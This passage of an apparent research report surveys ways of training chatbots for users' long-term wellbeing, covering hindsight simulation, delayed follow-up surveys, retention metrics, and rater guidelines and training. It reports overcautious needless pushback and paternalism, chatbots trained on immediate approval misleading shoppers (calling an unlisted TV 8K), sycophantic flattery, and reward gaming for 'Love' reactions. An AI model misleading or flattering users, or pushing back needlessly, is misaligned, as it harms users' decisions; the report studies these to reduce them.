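- *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) trains a model on final outcomes and derives a reward for each turn from it.
- *RELACE* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks, compares how likely the model finds each step before and after it sees how the task ended.

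The user's next message can also help in judging an answer. The judge in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) counts a simulated user's reply as criticism if it repeats an instruction that the model ignored, even if the reply contains no complaint. If the would-be café owner asks a second time how long the savings would last, the first answer probably didn't answer the question.

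Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. The reward for each answer can then be the change in the prediction after that answer. Suppose the predicted chance that the user will later be glad of the advice starts at 40%, rises to 60% after a question about the rent, falls to 50% after some flattery, and reaches 80% after a revised budget. If the user is later glad, the rewards are 0.2 for the question, −0.1 for the flattery and 0.3 for the budget, and the remaining 0.2 is added when the outcome is known. These add up to 0.6, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting prediction (0.4). The same 0.4 is subtracted for every conversation from this starting point, so the method spreads the reward over the answers without changing which conversations score best.

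The predictor needs a record of real outcomes to learn from, and someone still has to choose the right outcome to predict. A model that predicts whether the user will click thumbs up would only divide the old reward into smaller pieces.

Raters can also compare two whole conversations, and training then favours the kind that ends in greater clarity or less regret. This avoids scoring each answer, but Anderson and colleagues consider it the most expensive option because someone has to collect the outcomes over time. Existing data is little help because, as *MUSIC* (2025) points out, the two conversations in a standard preference pair usually differ only in the last answer. A reward model trained on such pairs learns little about detecting a problem that builds up over ten answers. *MUSIC* therefore creates pairs whose differences run through the whole conversation.

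### Judging after a simulated outcome

A rater who has read the whole conversation still has to guess how the café will do, and the model's answers may have influenced that guess. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. *RLHS* distinguishes foresight value, the benefit a person expects after the conversation given what they now believe, from hindsight value, the benefit a separate model of the world predicts given what the person then does.

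Suppose a successful café is worth 100 to the user, a failed one is worth −100, and the real chance of success is 30%. Answer A convinces the user that the chance is 60%, so they expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 and open the café. Answer B leaves them with an accurate estimate of 30%, so they wait, which is worth 0. A rater who shares the user's beliefs prefers A. In hindsight, A is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 on average, while B is still worth 0.

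An answer can raise its foresight value just by making the user more hopeful, but its hindsight value changes only if the user acts differently, because the user's hopes don't affect the simulated rent or the number of customers. This holds only if the answer doesn't also sway the simulation, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulation's prompt.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose each month's benefit falls within a fixed range and counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous month's. Liang and colleagues' bound then implies that N months of hindsight can miss at most 0.9^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two answers. This limit is 66% for three months, 25% for a year and 2% for three years. If the user's savings last four months, a three-month simulation could make a café that will soon fail look healthy.

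#### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues worked mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer could buy one of three products, such as three televisions, or buy nothing. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, chose a product and judged which of two shops had given better service, with no people involved in the training. For immediate feedback, it was given only the conversations and its own choice. For partial hindsight, it was also told whether the chosen product met the requirement. The training data had 10,000 comparisons for this task and 10,000 for each of two others, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

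A utility score measured how well the customer did:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

In one example, a customer needed an 8K television. Options A and C were both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing gave no resolution. Buying C scores 1 (1,438/1,438), buying A scores 0.77 (1,438/1,860), and buying nothing scores 0. Buying B scores −1 if an unstated resolution counts as a failure. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K option, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

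Satisfaction rose while utility fell during training on immediate feedback. The table shows the final results for Llama 2 7B, with both measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
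| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Hindsight made a large difference, but 0.18 is still low, since a customer who left without buying anything would score 0. The smaller simulator, which was the chatbot's own model, did nearly as well as one ten times its size. That is encouraging, but checking whether a television is 8K takes much less skill than predicting how a café's first year will go.

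#### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people the same kind of shopping task. Half used one version of a Llama 3 8B chatbot and half used the other. Participants rated the service out of 5 after making their choice. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and decided whether to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
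|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so an ordinary preference test would have given the developer no reason to choose the one that served users much better. However, the purchases were imaginary and the whole study took about five minutes, so it is better evidence of how people react to learning the outcome than of how they would judge a chatbot after living with a real purchase.

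The researchers also compared the simulated judge with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The judge chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a judge that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching all ten.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, though the models were trained only on shopping conversations. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models prefer true answers to tempting false ones, the model trained on hindsight feedback was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content, accuracy on question answering was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight feedback. Most of the gap between the two trained models came from the drop after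 immediate feedback. Scores differed little on a sycophancy test, which measured how much answers changed with the user's stated preferences: 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

#### From televisions to cafés

Hindsight helps only with what the judge sees. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and scored 770/950, or 0.81. A judge who learns only that the dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to penalize the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper one.

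Needless pushback can go unnoticed in the same way. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they never found out whether a suitable product had been available. Similarly, a user whom the model talks out of opening a good café will never see it succeed. A simulation could show how the café would have done. A protocol for personal advice should include such cases, because otherwise feedback given in hindsight will teach the model that discouragement is safe.

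The café example also lacks a table of correct features. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, since it can't influence them. But the errors can still make the advice bad. If the real chance of success is 30% and the simulator behaves as though it were 60%, training will favour telling people to open cafés. The conversation is also harder to leave out of the simulator's prompt, because good advice may change the plan, for example by persuading the user to negotiate a shorter lease. One solution is to give the simulator only the user's circumstances and the actions they take, without the model's arguments for those actions.

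There is also no known right choice. One user might lose half their savings and be glad they tried, while another might regret the same loss for years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the same outcome can have different value for different people, and suggest personalised simulations as future work. For now, a team could have raters read several simulated futures for each answer, in proportion to how likely they are, so that they don't reject a sensible plan because of one unlucky year. Using the same rent rise and local competition for both answers would also keep the comparison from depending on luck.

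### Asking users days or weeks later

Raters can also judge a conversation after a real outcome, without a simulator. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate the same conversation twice. BITE asks for the first rating when someone discusses a topic such as travel, shopping or job applications with a chatbot. It then monitors their Gmail for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows them the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

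Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 conversations on the tracked topics and rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned that the employer had repealed it.

The drop in trust is plausible but not well established. Trust was the only one of five measures to reach statistical significance (p = 0.045), and testing five measures makes one such result more likely by chance. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, where people can check an answer within hours. The survey may also have changed people's opinions, since one participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how affirming the chatbot was.

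#### Who replies

Although these participants earned up to $100, they gave second ratings for only 39% of their conversations, partly because BITE prompted them only when it found a matching email. Ordinary users would probably reply less often, and the outcome may affect who replies. Suppose 1,000 users open cafés and 300 succeed. If 20% of the successful owners answer a survey but only 5% of the others do, the company will get 60 replies from successful owners and 35 from the rest. Its data will show a 63% success rate when the real rate is 30%.

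Some users report back without being surveyed. Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later told Claude "it wasn't me". Developers don't need to ask for such remarks, but if they read each conversation separately, they will miss any that users make in a new conversation.

#### Privacy

Tracking the consequences of a conversation means learning a lot about the user's life. BITE keeps browsing records on the user's own computer. At each follow-up, it asks permission to share only the records of relevant websites visited between the conversation and the email. Users can refuse each time. One participant still found the research "a bit personal".

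Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be optional and to collect as little as possible. A survey with two questions and no browsing data would meet those aims better than BITE, but the developer would learn less about why someone changed their mind. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, especially when the subject is something like debt or a failing marriage.

#### Other causes of the outcome

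A café can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as repairs that close the road outside. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore make no causal claims and treat an email only as a good moment to ask for feedback. To measure a model's effect, a company has to assign users to different models at random, so that events like road closures affect each group about equally.

Such a trial needs many replies. Suppose users rate their decision out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a better model raises the average by 2 points. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × 20² / 2² = 1,600 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 20 replies, the company has to ask 32,000 people in each group. A large company can do that, but it would learn only which model did better overall, not which answers were responsible.

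Delayed surveys are therefore more useful at first for choosing between models than for training them. Anderson and colleagues recommend the same order, with training on follow-ups only where researchers have validated them. Delay also makes training harder. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, users answering a six-month survey would be rating a model the company had already replaced twice. The company could instead use old surveys to train a model that predicts later ratings from the text of a conversation, reward new models with those predictions, and keep surveying users to check whether the predictions are still accurate.

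### When "long-term value" means coming back

When companies that run recommender systems moved on from clicks, they mostly chose retention, meaning whether people keep using the service, because they could measure it for every user without asking. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) accurately calls retention a "long-term business metric". *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of 24 million Pinterest users, justifies the goal by its effect on growth and revenue. Retention does capture delayed reactions, since people leave a service that keeps disappointing them, but the warning from Denton and colleagues about compulsive use still applies.

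Meta has applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal of long-term satisfaction for training Meta AI, and they measured satisfaction by whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. This was too hard to predict from single answers, so they looked for a reaction that correlated with it. The "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to an answer, had the strongest correlation. When users gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of the answers they received on their first day, their odds of staying were 8% higher.

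They then trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimising for hearts could also make the model end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom gave refusals a heart.

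These results don't show that users were more satisfied in the long run. People who like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from them won't make them stay. Even if hearts did cause retention, a 28% increase would have little effect, because only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The share would rise to 0.128%. If each 10-percentage-point rise in that share increased the odds of staying by 8%, this rise would increase them by about 0.02%.

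Retention is especially misleading for personal advice, where a good answer may mean the user doesn't need to come back. A would-be café owner who returns every evening for reassurance counts as a success, while one who gets a clear budget and leaves to talk to the landlord looks like a lost user. A follow-up survey can avoid this by asking about the decision instead of the product, including whether the user understood the risks when they chose and whether they would make the same choice again. A user might answer yes to both even if they closed their café after a year.

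## Training raters to apply wellbeing principles

Few users answer follow-up surveys, and their replies come late, so most judgements will still come from raters who don't know how things turned out for the user. A developer can still ask these raters to judge answers by the user's longer-term wellbeing. But if the only instruction is to pick the answer that is better for this person's life, one rater will think about the user's savings, another about a dream the user might regret giving up, and a third will pick the friendlier answer. To get usable judgements, the developer has to decide what counts as good for a user, describe what that looks like in an answer, and find and train people who can recognise it.

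### Choosing the principles

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that a team could start from. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic treats flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude needn't teach them.

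OpenAI's Model Spec has a narrower passage on sycophancy that is easier to test. The model should not flatter users or change its answer to a factual question because the user has taken a side. When people ask for criticism of their ideas, OpenAI wants the model to be a "firm sounding board". A rater can check whether an answer criticises the café plan, but it is much harder to judge from one message what the user would endorse on reflection.

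*Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) lists the eight principles behind HumaneBench, a test from the organisation Building Humane Technology: respecting users' attention, enabling meaningful choices, enhancing people's capabilities, protecting dignity and safety, fostering healthy relationships, prioritising long-term wellbeing, being honest and transparent, and designing for equity and inclusion. The developers put 800 scenarios to 15 models and scored the answers from −1 to 1. In one scenario, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. By default, all the models behaved acceptably on most principles. When told to disregard the principles, more than two-thirds became actively harmful and only four still behaved acceptably. ForkLog reports that the models improved by an average of 16% when told to prioritise wellbeing.

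That 16% suggests that a team planning to train raters should try putting its guideline in the system prompt before it pays for new judgements, because a model may already be able to follow the principles when it reads them. Training is then worthwhile only if it improves on the prompt's result or makes the model keep following the principles when instructed to drop them.

Any list of wellbeing principles reflects the people who wrote it. The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores models on seven dimensions of a good life. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) took six of them, including health, close relationships and financial stability, from the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele. The seventh, faith and spirituality, draws on work by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route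 to flourishing rather than part of it.

The extra dimension can change a model's result considerably, because the benchmark combines the scores with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A model with 90 on each of the first six dimensions would score 90 overall. If it got 30 on faith, the total would fall to 77. HumaneBench's co-developer Andalib Samandari told Rumage that its principles are "our view on what being humane means", and that other cultures might want something different.

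VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. For advice about a café, a team could similarly start with principles that both a cautious saver and a committed risk-taker would accept. Both would probably want to understand a serious risk before deciding, hear accurate figures and make the decision themselves. They would disagree about whether the café is worth the risk, so the guideline should leave that question out.

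### Turning principles into visible signs

The instruction to "prioritise long-term wellbeing" doesn't specify what raters should look for in an answer. Anderson and colleagues propose three signs that a rater can see in a single answer: it helps the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, invites them to take another person's perspective, and separates emotional support from endorsement. In the café conversation, "it makes sense that you're excited" is support because it is about the user, while "you're going to make this work" is endorsement because it makes a prediction about the café that the model has no grounds for.

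Anderson and colleagues consider using such signs the way to make training account for long-term effects that takes the fewest resources. They chose the signs because psychologists have linked them to wellbeing, but researchers still need to check whether answers with these signs lead to better outcomes.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned 26 benchmarks into 809 signs of model behavior, 460 desirable and 349 harmful. A language model drafted the signs, and experts then revised, merged or removed them. In one test, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the model to choose. The desirable sign is that the model invites the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests. It doesn't count if the model writes the comparison itself, because that leaves the learner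 nothing to reason about.

Two details of their method would suit human raters. First, each sign has a short rule for what to do when the model shows a behaviour early in a conversation and contradicts it later. Second, the judge, a language model, decides only whether the behaviour is present and isn't told whether it counts for or against the model. Human raters will often guess which it is, but asking them what an answer does before asking whether they like it should still make the two judgements easier to separate.

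Rater guidelines need to describe signs of harmful behaviour as well as desirable behaviour. Across ten models, ImpactBench found that models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for one. On learning and skills, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They do suggest that a model can score well on desirable behaviours and still often behave harmfully.

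Raters can't check some principles by reading a single answer. To check whether a model changes its facts to suit the user, a team has to compare its answers to two prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. A user's dependence on a model develops over many conversations. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, a HumaneBench developer acknowledges that testing one turn at a time has this limit, but still expects it to reveal useful patterns.

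### A sample guideline, applied to the café

A guideline for rating personal advice could begin: "Mark each statement yes, no or can't tell. Judge by what the user has told the model, not by what you would do with the money. A risk is serious if it could cause a loss that the user would need years to recover from."

The table shows how six statements apply to the encouraging answer, A, and the cautious answer, B. In the last column, B replies to a different user, who has already said that they have run a café before, have agreed the rent and have a year of reserves.

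| Statement | Counts | A | B | B, to the experienced owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges what the user hopes for or feels | For | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Praises the plan or predicts success without a reason from the user's situation | Against | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Raises a serious risk that the user has not dealt with | For | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Leaves the verdict open where important facts are missing | For | No | Yes | Does not apply |
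| 5. Invites the user to consider someone else whom the decision affects | For | No | No | No |
| 6. Questions something the user has already settled | Against | No | No | Yes |

B does better with the original user, but the same words are needless pushback for the experienced owner. Without statement 6, raters could learn that doubt in an answer is always a good sign. The marks also show how to improve the answers. B should open by recognising the user's excitement, and both answers should mention the spouse, who may own half the savings.

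The marks shouldn't be added up mechanically, because a weighted sum can hide one serious failure. Raters can mark the statements and then say which answer they prefer overall and how strongly. If many raters mark answer A down on statements 2 and 3 but still prefer it, the developer should read their reasons before deciding that they are wrong.

### How good principles misfire

A value that sounds harmless can reward the wrong answers once it is turned into scoring criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta with language models as judges. They started from 3,602 values that AI models had expressed in real conversations and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

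Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised its conceptual opposite.

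The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, and the models trained to suppress it did so in 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of tests, about 2 points below the first group and 1 point above the second. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

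These are small changes to a rate that was high anyway, although the gap was still growing when training stopped, up from 1.66 points at step 500. The researchers had also searched for values that would cause trouble. When they instead picked 20 values at random, emphasising a value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wellbeing principles can make models sycophantic without anyone intending it, but poor evidence that they generally do. Human raters may or may not apply the word "supportive" more sensibly than a model judge did.

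The wording of the rubrics is the most likely cause of the inappropriate agreement. "Validates their views" treats support and endorsement as the same thing, a confusion that Anderson and colleagues want to avoid. The sample guideline separates them into statements 1 and 2. Of the 20 emphasised values, all except mentorship raised inappropriate agreement above the neutral average. Mentorship may be the exception because people expect a mentor to criticise.

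Raters can also go wrong by applying a principle to someone it doesn't fit. ImpactBench counts it as harmful when a model completes a student's task without teaching them anything. That makes sense for homework, but raters who applied it to every request would penalise a model for giving the would-be café owner a finished budget, as requested.

A team can catch many such problems before hiring raters. It can write pairs of equally warm answers in which one agrees with a user who is wrong and the other corrects them, then score both with the draft guideline. If the agreeable answer scores higher, the guideline needs rewording. The team should repeat the test with users who are right, to check that the guideline doesn't favor answers just because they correct the user.

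### Selecting raters

Who should apply the guideline depends on the raters' role, which developers seldom specify. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under evidence, raters tell the designers things the designers don't know, about facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, a representative group decides how the model should behave, and the designers accept the decision even if they disagree.

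Each role calls for different people, questions and checks, as the café shows:

| Role | Question to the rater | Whom to recruit | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this answer follow our guideline on risky decisions? | People who learn to apply the guideline | Compare with the designers' own scores |
| Evidence about facts | Is the estimate of how long the savings would last correct? | People who know small-business finance | Look for agreement between raters |
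| Evidence about a community | Would most people planning a business find this tone respectful? | A representative sample of those people | Keep the full split of votes |
| Authority | Should the model raise doubts that nobody asked for? | A random, representative group of the public | Check that the selection and voting were fair |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 mostly used raters as an extension of the researchers' own judgment. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work came closer to treating raters' judgments as evidence, since it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

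A team mixes the roles if it wants to know what the public thinks of an answer but removes raters who disagree with the designers. It then learns mainly what the designers think. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views.

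Raters trained to apply a company's wellbeing guideline are doing what Coyne calls extension, which means applying the company's judgment in place of their own. The company can defend that choice, but it shouldn't present the resulting model as what people said they wanted. Coyne worries that such claims make responsibility seem to pass from the developer to the raters. He mainly recommends splitting the task and choosing the right role for raters in each part. A team could have accountants check the savings estimate, ask prospective business owners about the tone, and have raters apply its guideline to the rest.

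Choosing raters by background is unlikely to replace this training. Prolific, a company that supplies raters, found in more than 100,000 comparisons that demographics explain about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Its raters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet models trained on their pooled choices still became sycophantic. Representative sampling still matters when raters' judgments carry authority, because the group's legitimacy depends on it, even if a different group would have voted much the same way.

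Three to five raters per item is standard, but The Decoder reports new Google research finding that this is often too few. That research, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), describes a trade-off, because each extra rater on one item uses money that could have paid for another item. To capture the range of opinion, a team needs fewer items and many more raters on each.

Suppose one rater in five would notice that the café plan puts a spouse's money at risk. The chance that at least one rater notices is 49% with three raters, 67% with five, and 89% with ten. If training raised the share who notice from one in five to one in two, three trained raters would catch the problem 88% of the time, almost as often as ten untrained ones. Catching the problem helps only if the developer doesn't discard marks made by only a minority of raters.

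### What is known about training them

In the closest experiment in AI research, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of getting people to apply a chosen standard when comparing behaviour in a simple simulated delivery task. One standard was the reward a stretch of behaviour had collected. Another was regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available choices. The researchers showed some people the relevant numbers, trained others to apply the standard without them, and in a third study changed the wording of the question. All three methods brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended standard.

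Raters can therefore learn to judge by something other than their first reaction, and even the wording of the question helps. But there was a correct way to apply each standard in the delivery task because its rewards were known, whereas nobody can calculate the regret of opening a café from the text of an answer.

Personnel psychologists have studied a problem closer to this one for decades, because managers also disagree about what good performance looks like. Their most successful method is frame-of-reference training. A trainer defines each quality, shows examples of good, middling and poor performance, has people score practice cases, and then explains how their scores differ from those of experts. In 1994, Woehr and Huffcutt combined the available studies and found that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. A larger review by Roch and colleagues in 2012 put the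 effect at 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters with an effect of 0.50, and about 80% with an effect of 0.83.

The smaller estimate is the better one to plan with, and it is still a worthwhile gain for a short course. However, these studies measure accuracy by closeness to the experts' scores, so the training teaches people to apply the experts' standard, whether or not it is good. That suits raters whose job is to extend the experts' judgments to more cases or to provide evidence about facts. If the raters are meant to have authority of their own, the training would undermine the independence that gives the group its standing.

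A session for the café guideline could follow the same steps. Raters would read the six statements, look at answers that clearly pass or fail each one, and score 20 practice answers on their own. The trainer would then go through the disagreements. The user should be right or well prepared in about half of the practice cases, because raters who see only reckless plans will learn to reward doubt. A final set of new cases would show whether raters had learned the standard or just remembered the examples.

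OpenAI has reported the most extensive use of expert raters. In October 2025 it said that more than 170 clinicians had helped to improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, such as those involving psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the model. They wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts and rated answers from different models. When judging whether an answer was acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians have years of relevant training, so a developer should not expect crowdworkers to agree much more often after a short course.

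AI laboratories have disclosed little else about how they train raters. OpenAI published the instructions for its InstructGPT raters in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they want their models to follow. Neither appears to have published a course or instructions that teach ordinary raters to judge a user's longer-term wellbeing. Outsiders cannot tell whether such training exists or, if it does, how long it takes and whether it changes raters' choices.

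Even if a course succeeds, it may not make raters better at recognising advice that turns out well. A team could test this using past conversations in which users later said whether they would make the same choice again. It would train a randomly chosen half of its raters, then compare how well the two halves predict what the users said.

### Checking agreement

Raw agreement between raters can look impressive when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for statement 2, unsupported praise:

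| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 4 | 7 |
| First rater: no | 7 | 82 |

They agree on 86 answers out of 100. But each rater says no 89% of the time, so they would often agree even if they marked the answers at random. The chance that both say no is 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79, and the chance that both say yes is 0.11 × 0.11, or 0.01. Agreement by chance is therefore about 0.80. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

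κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.28 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table also shows that when one rater found unsupported praise, the other agreed only 4 times in 11.

In ImpactBench, the majority verdict of human experts matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That is less than the 86% above, but kappa was 0.667, because agreement by chance was only about 50%. For OpenAI's clinicians, 71% to 77% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician found half of the answers unacceptable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each found a fifth unacceptable. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often raters gave each verdict.

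Raters may need more training examples for desirable signs than for harmful ones. When the ImpactBench team ran its automated judge on the same conversations three times, pairs of runs agreed 93.3% of the time about harmful behaviours and 83.3% about desirable ones. The test covered only 12 signs and one model judge, but it seems plausible that people, too, find it easier to spot a flattering prediction than to decide whether an answer has invited someone to think.

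Raters can disagree for several reasons, and each needs a different response. Kraus and Kroll, in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, attribute some disagreement to unclear guidelines and inattentive raters, which better methods can reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues would have the team fix the question when raters read a criterion differently, whereas a real difference in values may justify giving different users different answers. Raters should also be able to say they don't know. When ten of ImpactBench's experts reviewed 87 of its judge's verdicts, they disagreed with 6 and were unsure about 11.

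The team should calculate agreement before raters discuss their answers, because discussion can produce a shared verdict without a shared understanding. It should not demand high agreement on every question. Two raters who disagree about whether the user has already stated the rent need to reread the prompt. But pressing raters to agree on whether a stranger should question someone's dream destroys the information the team hired them to provide. Coyne rules out agreement measures for authority and for evidence about a community, because the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know.

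### Whose idea of wellbeing

A wellbeing guideline lets a company decide what is good for people who may not have asked it to. The would-be café owner might value a year of running their own place more than the savings, while a rater who has learned to look for financial risk sees only a mistake. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that developers should build AI that actively supports human flourishing. But they warn that such a system can nudge users towards a narrow set of values while its designers think the nudges are kind.

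This objection also applies to training on immediate approval, because the company has still chosen what to count as good. But it is stronger against a wellbeing guideline, which allows a rater to mark an answer down for giving the user what they wanted.

Coyne's roles suggest different ways to respond. Under Extension, it is clear who is responsible, but Coyne accepts that leaving the decision to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Under Authority, a representative group would decide contested points, and could also choose the principles and leave a model to apply them. That would be more legitimate, but it wouldn't necessarily help the café owner, because a majority can be as cautious and paternalistic as a company.

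Laukkonen and colleagues emphasise consent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help them act on their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition". Anderson and colleagues build much the same idea into a product that gives the model three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator works through the problem with them, and a coach challenges them. When the model pushes back, it should briefly give a reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch to another role.

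For this to work in training, raters have to see which role the user chose. If the café owner chose a coach, an answer that asks whether they want a café or just want to leave their job does what they requested, but the same question is intrusive from a concierge. Raters should give Statement 2 and the accuracy of any figures the same weight in every role, because choosing a concierge doesn't mean agreeing to false assurances.

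Letting users choose a role only partly answers the objection. Someone may choose a concierge while calm and need a coach once they are caught up in an idea. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the model could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role, which is less heavy-handed than switching without asking. Designers still decide what a coach does and which role appears first on the screen. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people, and they want audits of these design choices and of which groups of users the model affirms and which it challenges.

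A user can also consent only for themselves. The spouse who owns half of the savings did not choose a concierge or a coach, so statement 5 belongs in the guideline whichever role the user has picked.

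## Whether rewarding friction and challenge makes models behave better

Better labels are only worth paying for if they produce a better model. The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on labels from raters who had learned to judge by wellbeing and one on labels from ordinary raters, and compare their behaviour. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models or answer keys supplied the labels. Hindsight feedback, for example, produced a chatbot that served shoppers better, but the judge during training was a model. These experiments show how a model changes when the labels reward something other than immediate approval, but not whether human raters would supply those labels.

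### Why a lower agreement rate proves little

A model can agree with a user or challenge them, whether the user is right or wrong. For example, two people planning to open cafés might each say their savings are enough, when one has a year of reserves and the other has four months.

| | Model agrees | Model challenges |
|---|---|---|
| User is right (a year of reserves) | Warranted agreement: "You've prepared well." | Needless pushback: "Are you sure you've thought about the risk?" |
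| User is wrong (four months) | Inappropriate agreement: "That should be plenty." | Justified challenge: "Four months is short for a new café." |

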